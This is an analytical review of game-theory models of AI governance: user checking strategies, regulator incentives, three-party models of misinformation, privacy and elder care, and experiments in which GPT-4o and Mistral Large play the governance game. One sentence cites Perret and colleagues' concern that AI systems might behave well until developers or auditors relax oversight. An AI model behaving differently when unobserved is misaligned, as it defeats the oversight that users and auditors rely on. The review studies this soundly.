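In the model of Bashir and colleagues, each user meets a developer for r = 10 rounds, and the developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. A safe developer loses c_P every round. An unsafe developer loses the penalty u whenever the user adopts its system. Each check reduces the user's payoff by m. The symbols here follow the three-party model; Bashir and colleagues write μ for ε, ε for m, b_c for b_P, c for c_P and v for u.

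Users choose among five strategies:

- **Always adopt**, without checking.
- **Never adopt.**
- **Tit-for-tat:** adopt in the first round, check every round, and adopt again only if the developer was safe.
- **Trusting:** start with tit-for-tat, but after θ safe rounds keep adopting and check only occasionally.
- **Distrusting:** start with tit-for-tat, but after θ unsafe rounds check only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

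Bashir and colleagues set θ to 3 and the later checking rate to 25%. A trusting user of a safe system therefore checks in the first three rounds and then, on average, in a quarter of the remaining seven rounds. That makes 4.75 checks in ten rounds, or 0.475m per round, compared with m for tit-for-tat.

The table gives each strategy's average payoff per round with b_U = 4 and ε = −0.2, the values in their main simulations.

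| User strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 − m | −0.08 − m |
| Trusting | 4 − 0.475m | −0.08 − m |
| Distrusting | 4 − m | −0.08 − 0.475m |

Users who follow any of the three checking strategies stop adopting after one bad round, so they suffer a tenth of the harm. Tit-for-tat never does better than the trusting strategy, because the two differ only in how much users check a safe developer.

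### Three stable outcomes

With more than one round and a positive checking cost, Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable.

| Outcome | What users do | When it is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Never adopt | ε below zero |
| Unsafe AI that everyone adopts | Always adopt | ε above zero and u below c_P |
| Safe AI that everyone adopts | Always adopt | u above c_P |

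When AI is harmful and the penalty is large enough, the top and bottom outcomes are both stable, so which one is reached depends on the starting point. The same is true in the three-party model when regulators cannot quit.

Checking helps here because it makes trying a system less risky. Users who never check gain by adopting only if more than 17% of developers are safe. For distrusting users with m = 0.1, about 3% is enough. Checking that takes little effort can therefore attract users, and so give developers a reason to comply, at a much lower share of safe developers than adoption without checking would require. It doesn't help when every developer is unsafe, because a lone user who checks still loses on the first round and also spends effort on the checks.

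In the safe outcome, users no longer check. When every developer is safe, a user who always adopts avoids the 0.475m a round that a trusting user loses to checking, so others copy that behaviour. The outcome is stable when u is above c_P, whatever the value of m. Once safe adoption is established in the model by Bashir and colleagues, a large enough penalty keeps developers safe without any help from users. Their conclusion that regulation alone cannot prevent a drift towards unsafe or unused AI therefore holds only for some starting points.

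It does so because the model applies the penalty to every unsafe sale, as if regulators always enforced. If regulators caught only one unsafe developer in three, a fine of 1.5 would deter no more than a guaranteed penalty of 0.5, which equals c_P here. In the three-party model, regulators also tend to stop enforcing when every developer complies, unless enough users are discerning. Users who have stopped checking would then be protected neither by regulators nor by their own checks.

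### How few checkers are enough

If the penalty is too small, users who check can make up the difference. Suppose that a share k of users follow any of the three checking strategies and the rest always adopt. From the payoffs, a developer's gain from being safe is

u − c_P + k(b_P − u)(1 − 1/r)

If no users check, a safe developer avoids the penalty but pays for the safety work. With b_P = 4, c_P = 0.5 and u = 0.1, it earns 0.4 less per round than an unsafe developer. But an unsafe developer loses nine of its ten sales to each user who checks. Each sale is worth 3.9 after the penalty, so the average loss is 3.51 per round for each of these users. Safe development becomes more profitable when the share of users who check, k, exceeds 0.4/3.51, or about 11%. The other 89% can adopt without checking and still get safe systems. This threshold is close to the one in eight discerning users who can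 keep regulators enforcing in the three-party model.

Checkers have more influence in longer relationships. In a single round they have no effect, because they discover the problem only after the sale. With two rounds instead of ten, about 21% of users would have to check, and with a hundred rounds about 10%. Bashir and colleagues write that longer interactions keep unsafe strategies attractive unless penalties grow too, but their condition for developers who face checking users implies the opposite.

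### Why the checkers disappear

The 11% of users who check protect everybody but lower their own payoffs, so their strategy loses followers to blind adoption, just as paying for a good media outlet does. If all developers are safe and m and u are both 0.1, a trusting user's payoff is 0.0475 lower per round than that of a user who always adopts. Safety declines only once fewer than 11% of users check. When more than 7% of developers are unsafe, the trusting strategy again does better than blind adoption, and the cycle repeats.

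If only these two user strategies remain, the averages follow as they did for the enforcement cycle. Over a full cycle, 11% of users check and 7% of developers are unsafe. As in the inspection game, each side's average behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Lowering the cost of checking therefore makes AI safer without increasing the share of users who check. At m = 0.5, the average share of checkers is still 11%, but about half of developers are unsafe. (The surviving checkers are then distrusting users, who waste less on unsafe developers.) Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly halves the share of checkers, to 6%, and makes developers no safer on average. A higher penalty makes developers safer on average only if it exceeds c_P.

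Bashir and colleagues rule out resting points at which blind adopters coexist with tit-for-tat or distrusting users. This appears to be a mistake, because their formulas exclude these points only when ε is above zero. When AI is harmful and the penalty is below c_P, these points can exist, and the populations cycle around them.

When ε is above zero, there is no cycle to improve the outcome. A user who checks and then stops adopting gives up something useful and has also spent effort on the check, so adopting without checking is better whatever developers do. If the penalty is small, everyone ends up using unsafe AI.

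Checking can also take more effort than it is worth. With ε = −0.2, once m exceeds about 1.07, or just over a quarter of the value of a safe system, no checking strategy is ever a user's best choice. Users do better by adopting every system if more than a sixth of developers are safe, and none otherwise.

### Simulations of imitation

Bashir and colleagues solved the replicator equations for three values of the checking cost m, with u = 0.1, c_P = 0.5 and ε = −0.2. At the lowest value, distrusting became the most common user strategy, and developers quickly moved to full compliance. At m = 0.5, the strategies of both groups cycled, and blind adoption was the most common user strategy most of the time. At m = 1, blind adoption dominated at first, but developers exploited it and adoption collapsed.

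The success at low m may be temporary. The stability analysis shows that for any m above zero, blind adopters can invade a population of checkers served by safe developers, though slowly. If the checkers are distrusting users, blind adopters need about 34 units of time to grow from 20% to 89% of users at m = 0.1, and about 340 at m = 0.01. Lowering m therefore delays the erosion of checking as well as improving the average, but a long delay looks the same as lasting safety in a simulation that ends before the erosion is complete.

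They also simulated finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers who copy one another under the Fermi rule. The trusting and distrusting strategies were most common when m was below about 0.2. Adding these strategies increased adoption at every checking cost they tried, even where other strategies were more common. At u = 1, blind adoption dominated, as expected when the penalty alone makes developers safe. When they repeated the simulations with ε = 0.2, most users adopted with or without these strategies, and developers complied only under a strong penalty.

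These simulations assume that mutations are rare, so each group is nearly always uniform and an 11% minority of checkers cannot last. Checking that takes little effort survives partly because copying is noisy. At m = 0.1, a blind adopter who appears among trusting users of safe AI has a 1.3% chance of taking over the group, barely more than the 1% chance of a strategy with no advantage. At m = 1, the chance is 4.7%.

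### Agents that learn from their own experience

Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which agents learn only from their own payoffs. Each agent keeps an estimate of what every strategy earns. After playing a strategy, it moves that strategy's estimate towards the payoff it received, by a fraction called the learning rate. The agent normally plays the strategy with the highest estimate, but with a probability called the exploration rate it picks one at random.

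They used 100 users and 100 developers, paired them at random in each episode, and averaged the results over 50 simulations. The penalty was again 0.1, below the cost of safety. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.01, the results changed with the checking cost as follows:

| Checking cost | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | The three checking strategies about equally common, blind adoption less so | Learn to comply |
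| m = 1 | Blind adoption rises, but some trusting users remain | Trusting users still deter most unsafe development |
| m = 1.5 | Fewer trusting users, more who never adopt | More become unsafe |
| m = 2 | Tit-for-tat and trusting users disappear quickly, and adoption collapses | Become unsafe |

Developers kept complying at higher checking costs when agents explored more. At an exploration rate of 0.1, 56% of developers still complied at m = 2, and most users adopted blindly. Faster learning had the opposite effect. With a learning rate of 0.2, compliance and adoption had both collapsed by m = 1.5. When Bashir and colleagues also cut exploration to 0.001, all developers were already unsafe at m = 1.

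Their explanation is that exploration keeps several strategies in use, so that a few trusting users can restrain developers. Some of that restraint comes directly from the random choices. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so at an exploration rate of 0.1 about 6% of users follow one of them by chance in any episode, more than half of the 11% needed. At a rate of 0.01, only 0.6% do.

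At m = 2, checking is never a user's best choice, so the users who check must be doing so because of random choices and inaccurate estimates. The 56% compliance therefore cannot mean that users have correctly learned to be vigilant. This is an argument for spot checks by somebody who doesn't decide each time whether a check is worth the money. A public body or a consumer group could do this, provided that users heard the results and stopped adopting unsafe systems.

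In both the imitation and learning models, burdensome checking combined with a weak penalty leads to unsafe AI that few people use, but the models differ in how burdensome checking must be. At m = 1, compliance collapses under the replicator equations but continues among Q-learners with the standard settings. Q-learners that learn quickly and rarely explore also fail at m = 1, so the difference seems to depend less on whether people imitate or learn than on whether a minority of checkers can persist. In the simulations, that persistence depends largely on the chosen exploration rate, and nobody has measured it for AI users.

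### Developers who wait to be trusted

The model makes checking look more wasteful than it has to be. Since a developer never changes its behaviour during the ten rounds, a user could learn whether it is safe from a single check in the first round. If users checked once, then either adopted for good or left for good, checking would reduce their payoff by an average of only 0.1m a round and would deter unsafe developers just as well. At m = 0.5, this strategy would beat blind adoption whenever more than 7% of developers were unsafe, compared with a threshold of about half for the checking strategies in the model.

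Later checks are valuable only if developers can change, and real firms can update a product after customers have come to rely on it. The exploiter in the 2020 model changes in this way, but Bashir and colleagues leave such a developer out. Their trusting users therefore bear the burden of continued checking without its main benefit. Perret and colleagues see the same danger in AI systems themselves, which might behave well until their developers or auditors relax oversight.

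Under the published payoffs, a developer that exploits trust would raise the number of checkers needed to deter unsafe behaviour. Suppose that it is safe for three rounds and unsafe afterwards, with u = 0.1. Over ten rounds it earns 37.8 from a blind adopter, compared with 35 for a developer that stays safe. It earns only about 24 from a trusting user, because it makes about 3.5 unsafe sales on average before the user stops adopting. Exploitation therefore pays unless more than 20% of users are trusting, nearly twice the share needed to deter a developer that is unsafe from the start.

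The checks could be much rarer if more users made them. If every user were trusting, checking about 4% of the time after the third round would be enough to make exploitation unprofitable. Users would still be tempted to leave these few checks to others.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* assumes that exploiters know exactly when their partner begins to trust them, which Han, Perret and Powers describe as the worst case for cooperation. They expect that a real provider would have to spend resources to learn when its customers begin to trust it, and they advise users not to reveal this. An AI developer may be able to learn this more easily than most firms, since it can see in its usage logs when a customer stops asking for sources or starts accepting answers without changes.

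## Three-party models of AI misinformation and privacy

Other research groups, mostly at Chinese universities, have built three-party models of users, AI companies and a regulator, which is always a government. These models also use the replicator equation but assume different payoffs, so comparing them with the trust models shows which results depend on one group's assumptions. In this section, TCC means that users adopt the product, developers behave well and the government regulates strictly.

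### True and false content

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, model companies whose AI produces either true or false content, which users adopt or ignore. A government that regulates gives truthful companies a reward F and fines the others αF. With the values that Li and colleagues use to compare different starting points,

- users gain 6y − 3 by adopting
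- developers gain 6x + F(1 + α)z − 10 by producing true content
- regulators gain 2 + xy by regulating

True content costs a developer 10 to produce. If users adopt it, the developer earns 3 and avoids reputational damage of 3. False content earns nothing even if users adopt it, so adoption directly rewards honest developers. In the trust models, by contrast, an unsafe product sells as well as a safe one.

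With these values, TCC is stable if the reward and the fine add up to more than 4. NDC, where the government regulates but developers produce false content that nobody adopts, is stable if they add up to less than 10. Li and colleagues ran the model from 64 starting points with totals of 2, 4, 11 and 22. Totals of 2 and 4 always led to NDC, and totals of 11 and 22 always led to TCC. The starting point made no difference in these runs because none used a total between 4 and 10, where both states are stable. With a total of 6 and every regulator enforcing, the populations reach TCC if more than two thirds of users adopt and more than half of developers are truthful at the start. They reach NDC if both shares start below those levels. Populations in the trust model can get trapped in a similar way when AI is harmful and regulators cannot quit.

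With other values, users adopt false content indefinitely. This can happen when missing out on AI content harms them more than the false content does, which corresponds to a risk factor above zero in the trust models.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can curb misinformation, but under their stability conditions either can if it is strong enough. With regulation, a reward and fine totalling more than 10 make truthfulness worthwhile for developers even if no users adopt. Without regulation, developers stay truthful as long as users adopt and revenue and reputational damage together exceed the cost of being truthful. In one set of simulations, revenue and reputational damage totalled 11 and the cost was 10, and developers became truthful at every fine Li and colleagues tried.

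They also recommend a balanced mix of rewards and fines, but the two are interchangeable in the model, because developers respond only to the total and the government neither pays the reward nor keeps the fine.

The most important assumption concerns the government's motive. Regulating gains it 6 but costs 9, and not regulating loses it 5. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the spread of misinformation, but in their payoff table the government incurs it even when all content is true. If the government incurred the loss only when developers produced false content, regulating at TCC would leave it 2 worse off instead of 3 better off, and it would stop for the same reason that regulators paid by detection rewards do.

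### Privacy in generative AI

Yao, Zhang and Deng (2025), in *A combined approach of evolutionary game and system dynamics*, model governments that choose strict or lax regulation, generative-AI companies that choose whether to improve their privacy protection, and users who choose whether to disclose personal data. They solve the model's replicator equations in system dynamics software, which treats the share of each group choosing a given strategy as a stock that rises or falls at the rate the equations give. The software adds no new behaviour to the model.

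A strict government pays a subsidy to companies that improve their protection. It fines companies that suffer a breach, keeps the fines, and gains in reputation when no breach occurs. At TCC, the government's reputational gain must exceed the sum of the extra cost of strictness, the subsidy, and the benefit it would get from free-riding on good companies under lax regulation. In the simulation of that state, the gain is 4 and the sum is 3.5. Companies must gain more from better protection, including the subsidy and the avoided fines and losses, than they spend on it. Users' gain from disclosure, including any reward the company offers, must outweigh the time and worry it involves.

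Users' choices depend only on what the company does, because they gain the same from strict regulation whether or not they disclose their data. Withholding data doesn't protect them. If the company has poor protection, all users face a 30% risk of a breach. If it has good protection, users who disclose face no risk, while those who withhold still face a 10% risk. This is a strange assumption for a privacy model, and it makes disclosure look safer than it is.

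Yao and colleagues conclude that subsidies work better than fines. In their model, a company that improves its protection always receives the subsidy, but it pays the fine only after a breach. When users withhold their data, better protection lowers the chance of a breach by only 20 percentage points, so a subsidy has five times the effect of a fine of the same size. Fining companies for poor protection, whether or not a breach followed, would remove most of this difference.

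The comparison is also uneven, because the runs on subsidies use a reputational gain of 4 for the government and those on fines use a gain of 1. With a gain of 4, the payoffs imply that companies change their behaviour if the subsidy is above 1.7 or the fine is above 6.5. With a gain of 1, a fine above 6.5 still works, but no subsidy does, because the government never regulates strictly and so never pays it.

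Subsidies can also be too large. Yao and colleagues found that the company improved its protection at a subsidy of 2, but that above 3 both the company and the government kept changing their behaviour. This happens because a strict government has to pay every company that complies. Once companies comply, the payoff table implies that the government does better to become lax if the subsidy is above about 2.65. Companies then lose the subsidy and stop protecting privacy, which makes strict regulation attractive again. The printed equations differ slightly from the table and give a limit of 3.1 instead of 2.65.

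Yao and colleagues took some parameters from published sources, but the sources often support the chosen values only loosely. They set the breach probability of a careless company at 0.3, citing a Chinese survey in which malicious software and phishing accounted for 34.4% of leaks and excessive data collection for 26.2%. Those figures are shares of leaks by cause, so they don't measure how often companies have leaks. They adjusted other values to produce each of the seven possible stable states, so the simulations cannot show which one to expect.

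### Paying older adults to use a service

In an earlier model, users do respond to the regulator. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An evolutionary game-based simulation study of a multi-agent governance system*, look at smart senior care in China, which uses sensors and online platforms to support older people. The government regulates strictly or loosely, providers keep or breach trust, and older adults use the service or don't. A strict government rewards trustworthy providers and pays older adults who use the service.

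Shi and colleagues identify two states that can be stable, TCC and NDC. In NDC, providers breach trust despite strict regulation, and nobody uses the service. With the study's main values, only TCC is stable, and the simulations reached it from every starting mix the team tried.

Older adults use the service because they receive a payment for using it under strict regulation. Without that payment, they lose 15 by using a trustworthy service, which is worth 120 to them, costs them 165 and comes with a general subsidy of 30. The payment adds 70. When Shi and colleagues cut it to 10, older adults stopped using the service. Conditional trust also links users to the regulator, but there an enforcing regulator earns more when more people adopt, whereas here every additional user costs the government money.

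At TCC, the government is only 10 better off under strict regulation than under loose regulation. Strict regulation brings it 200 in reputation and performance, but costs 50 more and requires a payment of 70 to providers and another 70 to users. Raising either payment to 90, or the cost of strict regulation by 20, made the simulations cycle. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cost of regulation has little influence on the government.

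Shi and colleagues tried fines from 0 to 250 and found that larger ones only brought the system to TCC faster. Providers would be trustworthy even without a fine, because reputation, the government's reward and the threat of paying compensation already outweigh the profit from cheating. Shi and colleagues still recommend higher fines and contrast their results with Tsebelis's argument that fines don't reduce violations. But that argument applies when the government would rather stop enforcing once everyone complies, which is not the case at the model's main parameter values.

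This is the case when the reward to providers is 90. If all older adults keep using the service, raising the fine from 10 to 110 then halves the average share of strict regulation, from 30% to 15%, and raises the average share of trustworthy providers only from 94% to 96%. That gain occurs only because the government keeps the fines. With strict regulation less common, older adults also receive fewer payments and would on average lose by staying. This calculation uses the published payoffs and the same averaging as for the enforcement cycle.

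Many of the model's numbers come from a 301-bed care home and official rules in Anhui Province, supplemented by earlier studies and expert advice. These sources give some costs a realistic scale, but the value of 200 assigned to the government's reputation and performance is a judgement, and the stability of TCC depends on it.

### Newer models of care for older adults

Shang and Mi (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of AI Health Assistant Adoption*, reach an optimistic conclusion that their basic payoffs contradict. Older adults decide whether to adopt an AI health assistant, platforms choose high or low quality, and the government decides whether to subsidise the platforms. A platform receives the same revenue and subsidy at either quality, so high quality only adds cost. The government gets the same public benefit from adoption whether or not it subsidises. High quality and subsidies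 therefore both disappear, just as safe development and enforcement do in the basic trust model.

Shang and Mi then add terms for competition, reputation and policy signals that make TCC stable under some conditions. Their three-dimensional plots show every path reaching TCC, but Shang and Mi say they added a "manual convergence force" to ensure this. The plots are therefore not evidence that the system would reach TCC by itself.

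*Digital inclusion, legal governance, and the adoption of smart care services* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is much more careful about its numbers. It labels each parameter as based on direct observation, indirect evidence or assumption. Procurement contracts inform the cost of intervention, company accounts suggest profit margins of 9–48%, and a survey found that 9.0–14.4% of older people used particular services.

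Hu and colleagues drew 2,000 sets of parameters from the resulting ranges, and TCC was stable in only 6.2% of them, usually because the government's condition failed. The conditions for developers and users were guaranteed to hold, since even the least favourable values in the chosen ranges leave developers no worse off at TCC for complying and users no worse off for adopting. The government's condition is more informative. It requires the extra public value that the government gets from well-run services under strong intervention to exceed the cost of intervening. At the main values, the extra value is 0.14 and the cost is 0.12. But Hu and colleagues had no data on how much more value strong intervention brings, and they warn against reading the 6.2% as a real-world probability.

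Their simulations also show that short runs can be misleading. When only 20% of governments and companies started with the better strategy and 11.6% of older adults initially used the services, usage fell below 0.1% by time 80 but rose above 99.99% by time 300. Li and colleagues stopped most of their simulations at time 10.

### Agreement across the models

The models differ most in what motivates the government and how regulation affects users.

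| Model | What the government or regulator gains by enforcing when developers comply | How regulation affects users' choices | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trust | Income from discerning users | Users refuse AI under an idle regulator | Illustrative |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly a fixed benefit and an avoided loss | Only through developers | Illustrative |
| Yao and colleagues | Reputation, minus subsidies | Only through developers | Partly reports and expert advice |
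| Shi and colleagues | Reputation and performance, minus payments | Through developers and a cash payment | Partly local prices and rules |
| Hu and colleagues | Extra public value from developers' returns | Through developers and support for users | Partly contracts, accounts and surveys |

In every model, good behaviour lasts under regulation only if the government has a reason to keep enforcing after developers comply. Any game of this kind will have some such condition, so agreement on it is weak evidence. It is more informative that the government's condition is the tightest or nearly the tightest in the models that draw on data. The models by Yao and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues also agree that large payments can undermine the government that makes them. Li and colleagues could not have found this, because the government in their model doesn't pay for its rewards.

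None of these models tests the main claim about discerning users, which is that they keep regulators honest. Older adults respond to strict regulation in the senior-care model because it pays them, and in the model of Hu and colleagues because it comes with training and financial help. No user refuses a product because the regulator has a poor reputation, so only the trust models support the claim.

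The models differ on the market's role because they rest on different assumptions about sales. In the models by Li, Yao, Shi, Hu and their colleagues, a developer that behaves badly loses revenue or reputation, so customers can discipline developers directly. In the trust models, customers can do this only if somebody tells them which products are safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can ex ante conformity assessment regulations contribute to trustworthy foundation models?*, also give the market a large role. They modelled the checks that the EU AI Act requires before high-risk systems go on sale, applied to large general-purpose models. They found that such checks may not be enough on their own, whether developers or independent assessors carry them out.

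The effect of fines depends just as much on how modellers write the payoffs. Hu and colleagues found that a higher fine greatly increased compliance. But an earlier version of their payoff table also penalised developers that complied, so stricter enforcement could make compliance less attractive.

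## Experiments with language models as the players

In every model so far, researchers specified how the players respond to their payoffs. In April 2025, Buscemi and colleagues instead described the three-party game to language models and let the models choose. They wanted to see how AI agents behave in the game, compare the results with evolutionary game theory, and anticipate what might happen if organisations used AI agents to help draft governance rules. They warn in their abstract that conditional trust may weaken cooperation, whereas Alalawi and colleagues found that it can sustain cooperation. The results behind this warning depend heavily on which language model played.

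### From payoff table to prompt

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes the same team's software, an open-source program of the same name that turns a game into text. The experimenter supplies a settings file, which lists the players, payoffs, number of rounds and language model, and a template in ordinary language with gaps. In each round, the program fills the gaps, sends each player its own prompt, reads the reply as a choice and works out the payoffs. It then adds the choices to the history that players see in the next round.

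In the governance experiments, the three players were called regulator, developer and user. In each game, a single model played all three roles, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral AI's Mistral Large. The players could not communicate, and a game lasted either one round or ten. The options were labelled A and B so that words such as "trust" would not influence the choice.

Buscemi and colleagues used the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues, with b_U = b_P = b_R = 4, c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5 and v = 0.5. They tried enforcement costs (c_R) of 0.5 and 5, risk factors (ε) of −0.1 and 0.2, and several detection rewards (b_fo).

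All experiments used the same template, so conditional trust appeared only as changes to the payoffs. The payoff list has 24 entries, three for each of the eight states, and conditional trust changes only the six entries for states with a trusting user and an idle regulator. A model has to infer from these six numbers that users now respond to the regulator's reputation.

The main text does not give the number of times each game was repeated. The team ran each game ten times in *FAIRGAME*. If it did the same here, a state that appeared in five of ten games could have a true frequency between about 24% and 76%, so small differences between conditions would be weak evidence of a real effect.

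### Results from a single round

The table compares the most common outcomes with the evolutionary model's predictions. "Ordinary trust" again means users cannot see whether the regulator enforces.

| Condition | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trust, c_R = 0.5 | TDD or the enforcement cycle if ε = 0.2, NDD if ε = −0.1 | Mostly refusal, but also TCC if ε = 0.2 and the reward is medium | Close to GPT-4o |
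| Ordinary trust, c_R = 5 | Mostly TDD if ε = 0.2, NDD if ε = −0.1 | Mostly refusal | TCC |
| Conditional trust, c_R = 0.5 | TCC | Mostly trust and cooperation | NDD |
| Conditional trust, c_R = 5 | Little or no adoption | Trust and cooperation, with some more defection | NDD |

Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. With GPT-4o, users went from mostly refusing AI to mostly trusting it, and developers and regulators also cooperated more. With Mistral Large, the common outcome became NDD (users refuse AI, and developers and regulators defect), even where enforcement costs were low and the theory predicts lasting cooperation.

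Each model's choices therefore matched the theory at one of the two enforcement costs, GPT-4o's at the low cost and Mistral Large's at the high one. This is weak evidence that either model responded to the cost. Under conditional trust, the prediction switches from cooperation to almost no adoption as c_R rises from 0.5 to 5, so a player that always gave the same answer would also match the theory at one of the two costs. GPT-4o did defect somewhat more at the high cost, but Mistral Large's usual outcome did not change.

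Some of the models' choices lowered their own payoffs. Under ordinary trust with ε = 0.2, a user who adopts gets 4 from a safe system and 0.8 from an unsafe one, while a user who refuses gets 0, so adopting is better whatever the other players do. But GPT-4o's users mostly refused when enforcement was expensive. In the same condition, Mistral Large's regulators mostly enforced the rules on compliant developers, which earned them −1 instead of the 4 they would have got by doing nothing.

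Mistral Large's response to conditional trust is easier to defend when unsafe AI is harmful. If a player expects everyone else to defect, NDD is a reasonable outcome. But a player with no idea what the others will do might treat each of the others' two options as equally likely. With ε = −0.1 and c_R = 0.5, a user would then gain 0.9 on average by trusting, and a regulator would gain 1.375 by enforcing, even without a detection reward. The answers alone don't show whether Mistral Large's players expected the others to defect or didn't do this calculation.

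Buscemi and colleagues describe the language models as more "pessimistic" than game theory predicts. That holds for Mistral Large under conditional trust with cheap enforcement, but when enforcement is expensive, both models cooperate more than the theory predicts in at least one condition. They also say that TDD was usually dominant in the evolutionary simulations, but GPT-4o's refusals are consistent with the evolutionary model when the AI is harmful. With ε = −0.1, cheap enforcement, ordinary trust and no reward, the finite-population chain spends about 96% of its time at NDD.

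Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the results come from training data. GPT-4o may have absorbed the public's partial distrust of AI, recent efforts to regulate it, and the varied safety records of companies. They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiments don't test it. Both models presumably learned from much the same public debate, so the hypothesis doesn't easily explain the main result, which is that they responded to conditional trust in opposite ways.

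One test would keep the payoffs and change the story, for example to diners, restaurants and hygiene inspectors. *FAIRGAME* tried this with the prisoner's dilemma, retelling it as a story about plane-crash survivors who decide whether to hunt together. Cooperation stayed high, but the models identified the game as the prisoner's dilemma when asked, so the test could not separate a cooperative tendency from knowledge of the game. The three-party game suits this test better because it is not a textbook example with a familiar solution.

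### Ten rounds and assigned personalities

In the ten-round games, the same three players met repeatedly and saw all earlier choices. When GPT-4o played, developers and regulators cooperated often at first and then less, while users rarely trusted throughout. TCC was most common when the cost of enforcement was low, unsafe AI was still useful and the detection reward was low. Raising the reward made users less likely to trust. When the cost of enforcement was high, users mostly refused to trust and developers mostly defected, though more regulators enforced as the reward rose.

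With Mistral Large, by contrast, trust and cooperation fell in the first few rounds and then recovered, and TCC was the most common outcome. Sometimes the players ended at TDD instead, where users adopted unsafe AI and regulators stayed idle. The paper contradicts itself about games with conditional trust. Its results section reports that Mistral Large still favoured TCC, but its discussion says that users would not trust in repeated games.

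Buscemi and colleagues suggest that repetition averages out the influence of training data and brings GPT-4o's choices closer to those the payoffs favour. But in a repeated game, a regulator that sees the history can also enforce the rules in one round to win a user's trust in the next. This is impossible in the evolutionary model, where players meet strangers, so the closer match could be a coincidence.

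They also gave one player at a time a personality, in one-round games with conditional trust, c_R = 0.5 and ε = −0.1. Users were risk-averse or risk-taking, developers aggressive or cooperative, and regulators lenient or strict. NDD was the main outcome in most of these games for both models. The exceptions were games with risk-taking users or cooperative developers, in which users sometimes trusted even though the developer and regulator defected, and some of GPT-4o's games with a lenient or strict regulator.

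Without personalities, GPT-4o had mostly cooperated at the same enforcement cost, so adding one sentence to one player's prompt was often enough to reverse the result. The two models agreed more closely when given personalities, and Buscemi and colleagues take this as a reason to specify personalities in future experiments, since doing so could make results easier to repeat. But the agreement has little value if it comes from a sentence that all but determines the answer, such as the statement in the risk-averse user's prompt that the user rejected new AI systems.

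### Adding a commentator

Balabanova and colleagues used the same software and the same two language models for their game with commentators. Each game had four players and one round. Both studies came out of the same workshop on modelling AI governance, and their author lists largely overlap, so neither is an independent check on the other.

Some results matched the equations' predictions. Commentators investigated more when being right brought a large reputational benefit (b_I). When that benefit was zero, they investigated more if being wrong carried a large penalty. Users nearly always adopted the AI system. When commentators reported on developers, the developers mostly complied and the regulators stayed idle, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o's commentators investigated more often than Mistral Large's.

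The language models' behavior differed from the theory's predictions when commentators reported on regulators. In the theory, this reporting keeps regulators enforcing as long as their income from adoption exceeds the cost. The models playing regulators mostly did not enforce, although Mistral Large enforced slightly more often than GPT-4o. Developers also complied less than the theory predicts.

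The parameter values may explain part of this. Balabanova and colleagues print a complete prompt from the version in which commentators report on developers, and it sets the enforcement cost at 5. If the games about regulators used the same cost, a regulator that enforced against a safe developer would have a payoff of −1, and the theory would also predict that regulators stop enforcing. The paper's finite-population results use a cost of 0.5, and at that cost, regulators that don't enforce do depart from the theory's prediction.

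The printed prompt differs from the text in other ways. It gives users a payoff of −0.2 for adopting an unsafe system on a careless recommendation. That corresponds to ε = −0.1, but the paper reports ε = 0.2 and attributes the high adoption to the fact that users always gain by adopting. One of the regulator's payoffs also fits a detection reward of about 5 instead of the stated 1. Either the example is not typical of the experiments or the paper misreports their settings.

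### Labels that may have confused the players

Another problem with the printed prompt is that it doesn't specify which action is option A and which is option B, so a player has to work this out from 64 payoffs. The prompt opens with a short story about an AI ecosystem, in which the regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or requires verification. The developer either moves quickly and accepts some risk or takes a cautious approach, and the user either rejects new AI systems or adopts them. The uncooperative action comes first for all three players in the story, but in the payoff list option A is the cooperative action and option B is the uncooperative one.

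A developer that wanted to be cautious might match the second action in the story with the second option and choose B, which the program would record as unsafe development. This mistake would affect all four players except the commentator, whose actions come in the same order as its options.

The three-agent experiments probably had the same problem. Their personality descriptions repeat the phrases of this story almost word for word, which suggests that the players were given the same introduction. Mistral Large usually ended at NDD even when the regulator's prompt described it as requiring verification before deployment. This would also fit, since a strict regulator that chose B by mistake would appear in the data as an idle one. But lenient regulators mostly ended at NDD too, and confusion over labels cannot explain both results.

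The users' choices in the four-agent game are evidence against widespread confusion. Users nearly always chose option A, which gave them the higher payoffs. If they had followed the order of the story, A would have meant rejecting AI. The results for regulators and developers are consistent with both readings. When commentators reported on developers, for example, regulators nearly always chose B, but they may have done so to save money or because they thought B meant requiring verification.

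Swapping the labels in half of the games would settle the matter at little expense. Neither study reports doing this, though Balabanova and colleagues say that future research will examine the wording of the options.

A later study with FAIRGAME labels cooperation and defection inconsistently. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They count option A as defection, but their payoff table gives both players 6 when both choose A and calls this the reward for mutual cooperation. The original FAIRGAME experiments used the same numbers as penalties, so the study probably coded the choices correctly and only misdescribed the payoffs. If the prompt did present the numbers as rewards, the study has confused cooperation with defection.

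Huynh and colleagues also ran their games in English and Vietnamese, and the choice of language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model. Buscemi and colleagues had found similar differences between five languages in *FAIRGAME*, where Mistral Large was the least consistent. A prediction about trust in regulators should not depend on the language of the prompt unless the experiment is meant to represent people in different countries.

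### Single answers and long-run shares

The governance experiments measure how often the language models give each answer to a prompt. No player copies a more successful one, and no strategy spreads or dies out. Buscemi and colleagues nevertheless compare these frequencies with the stationary distributions of Alalawi and colleagues, which come from a long process of imitation and mutation.

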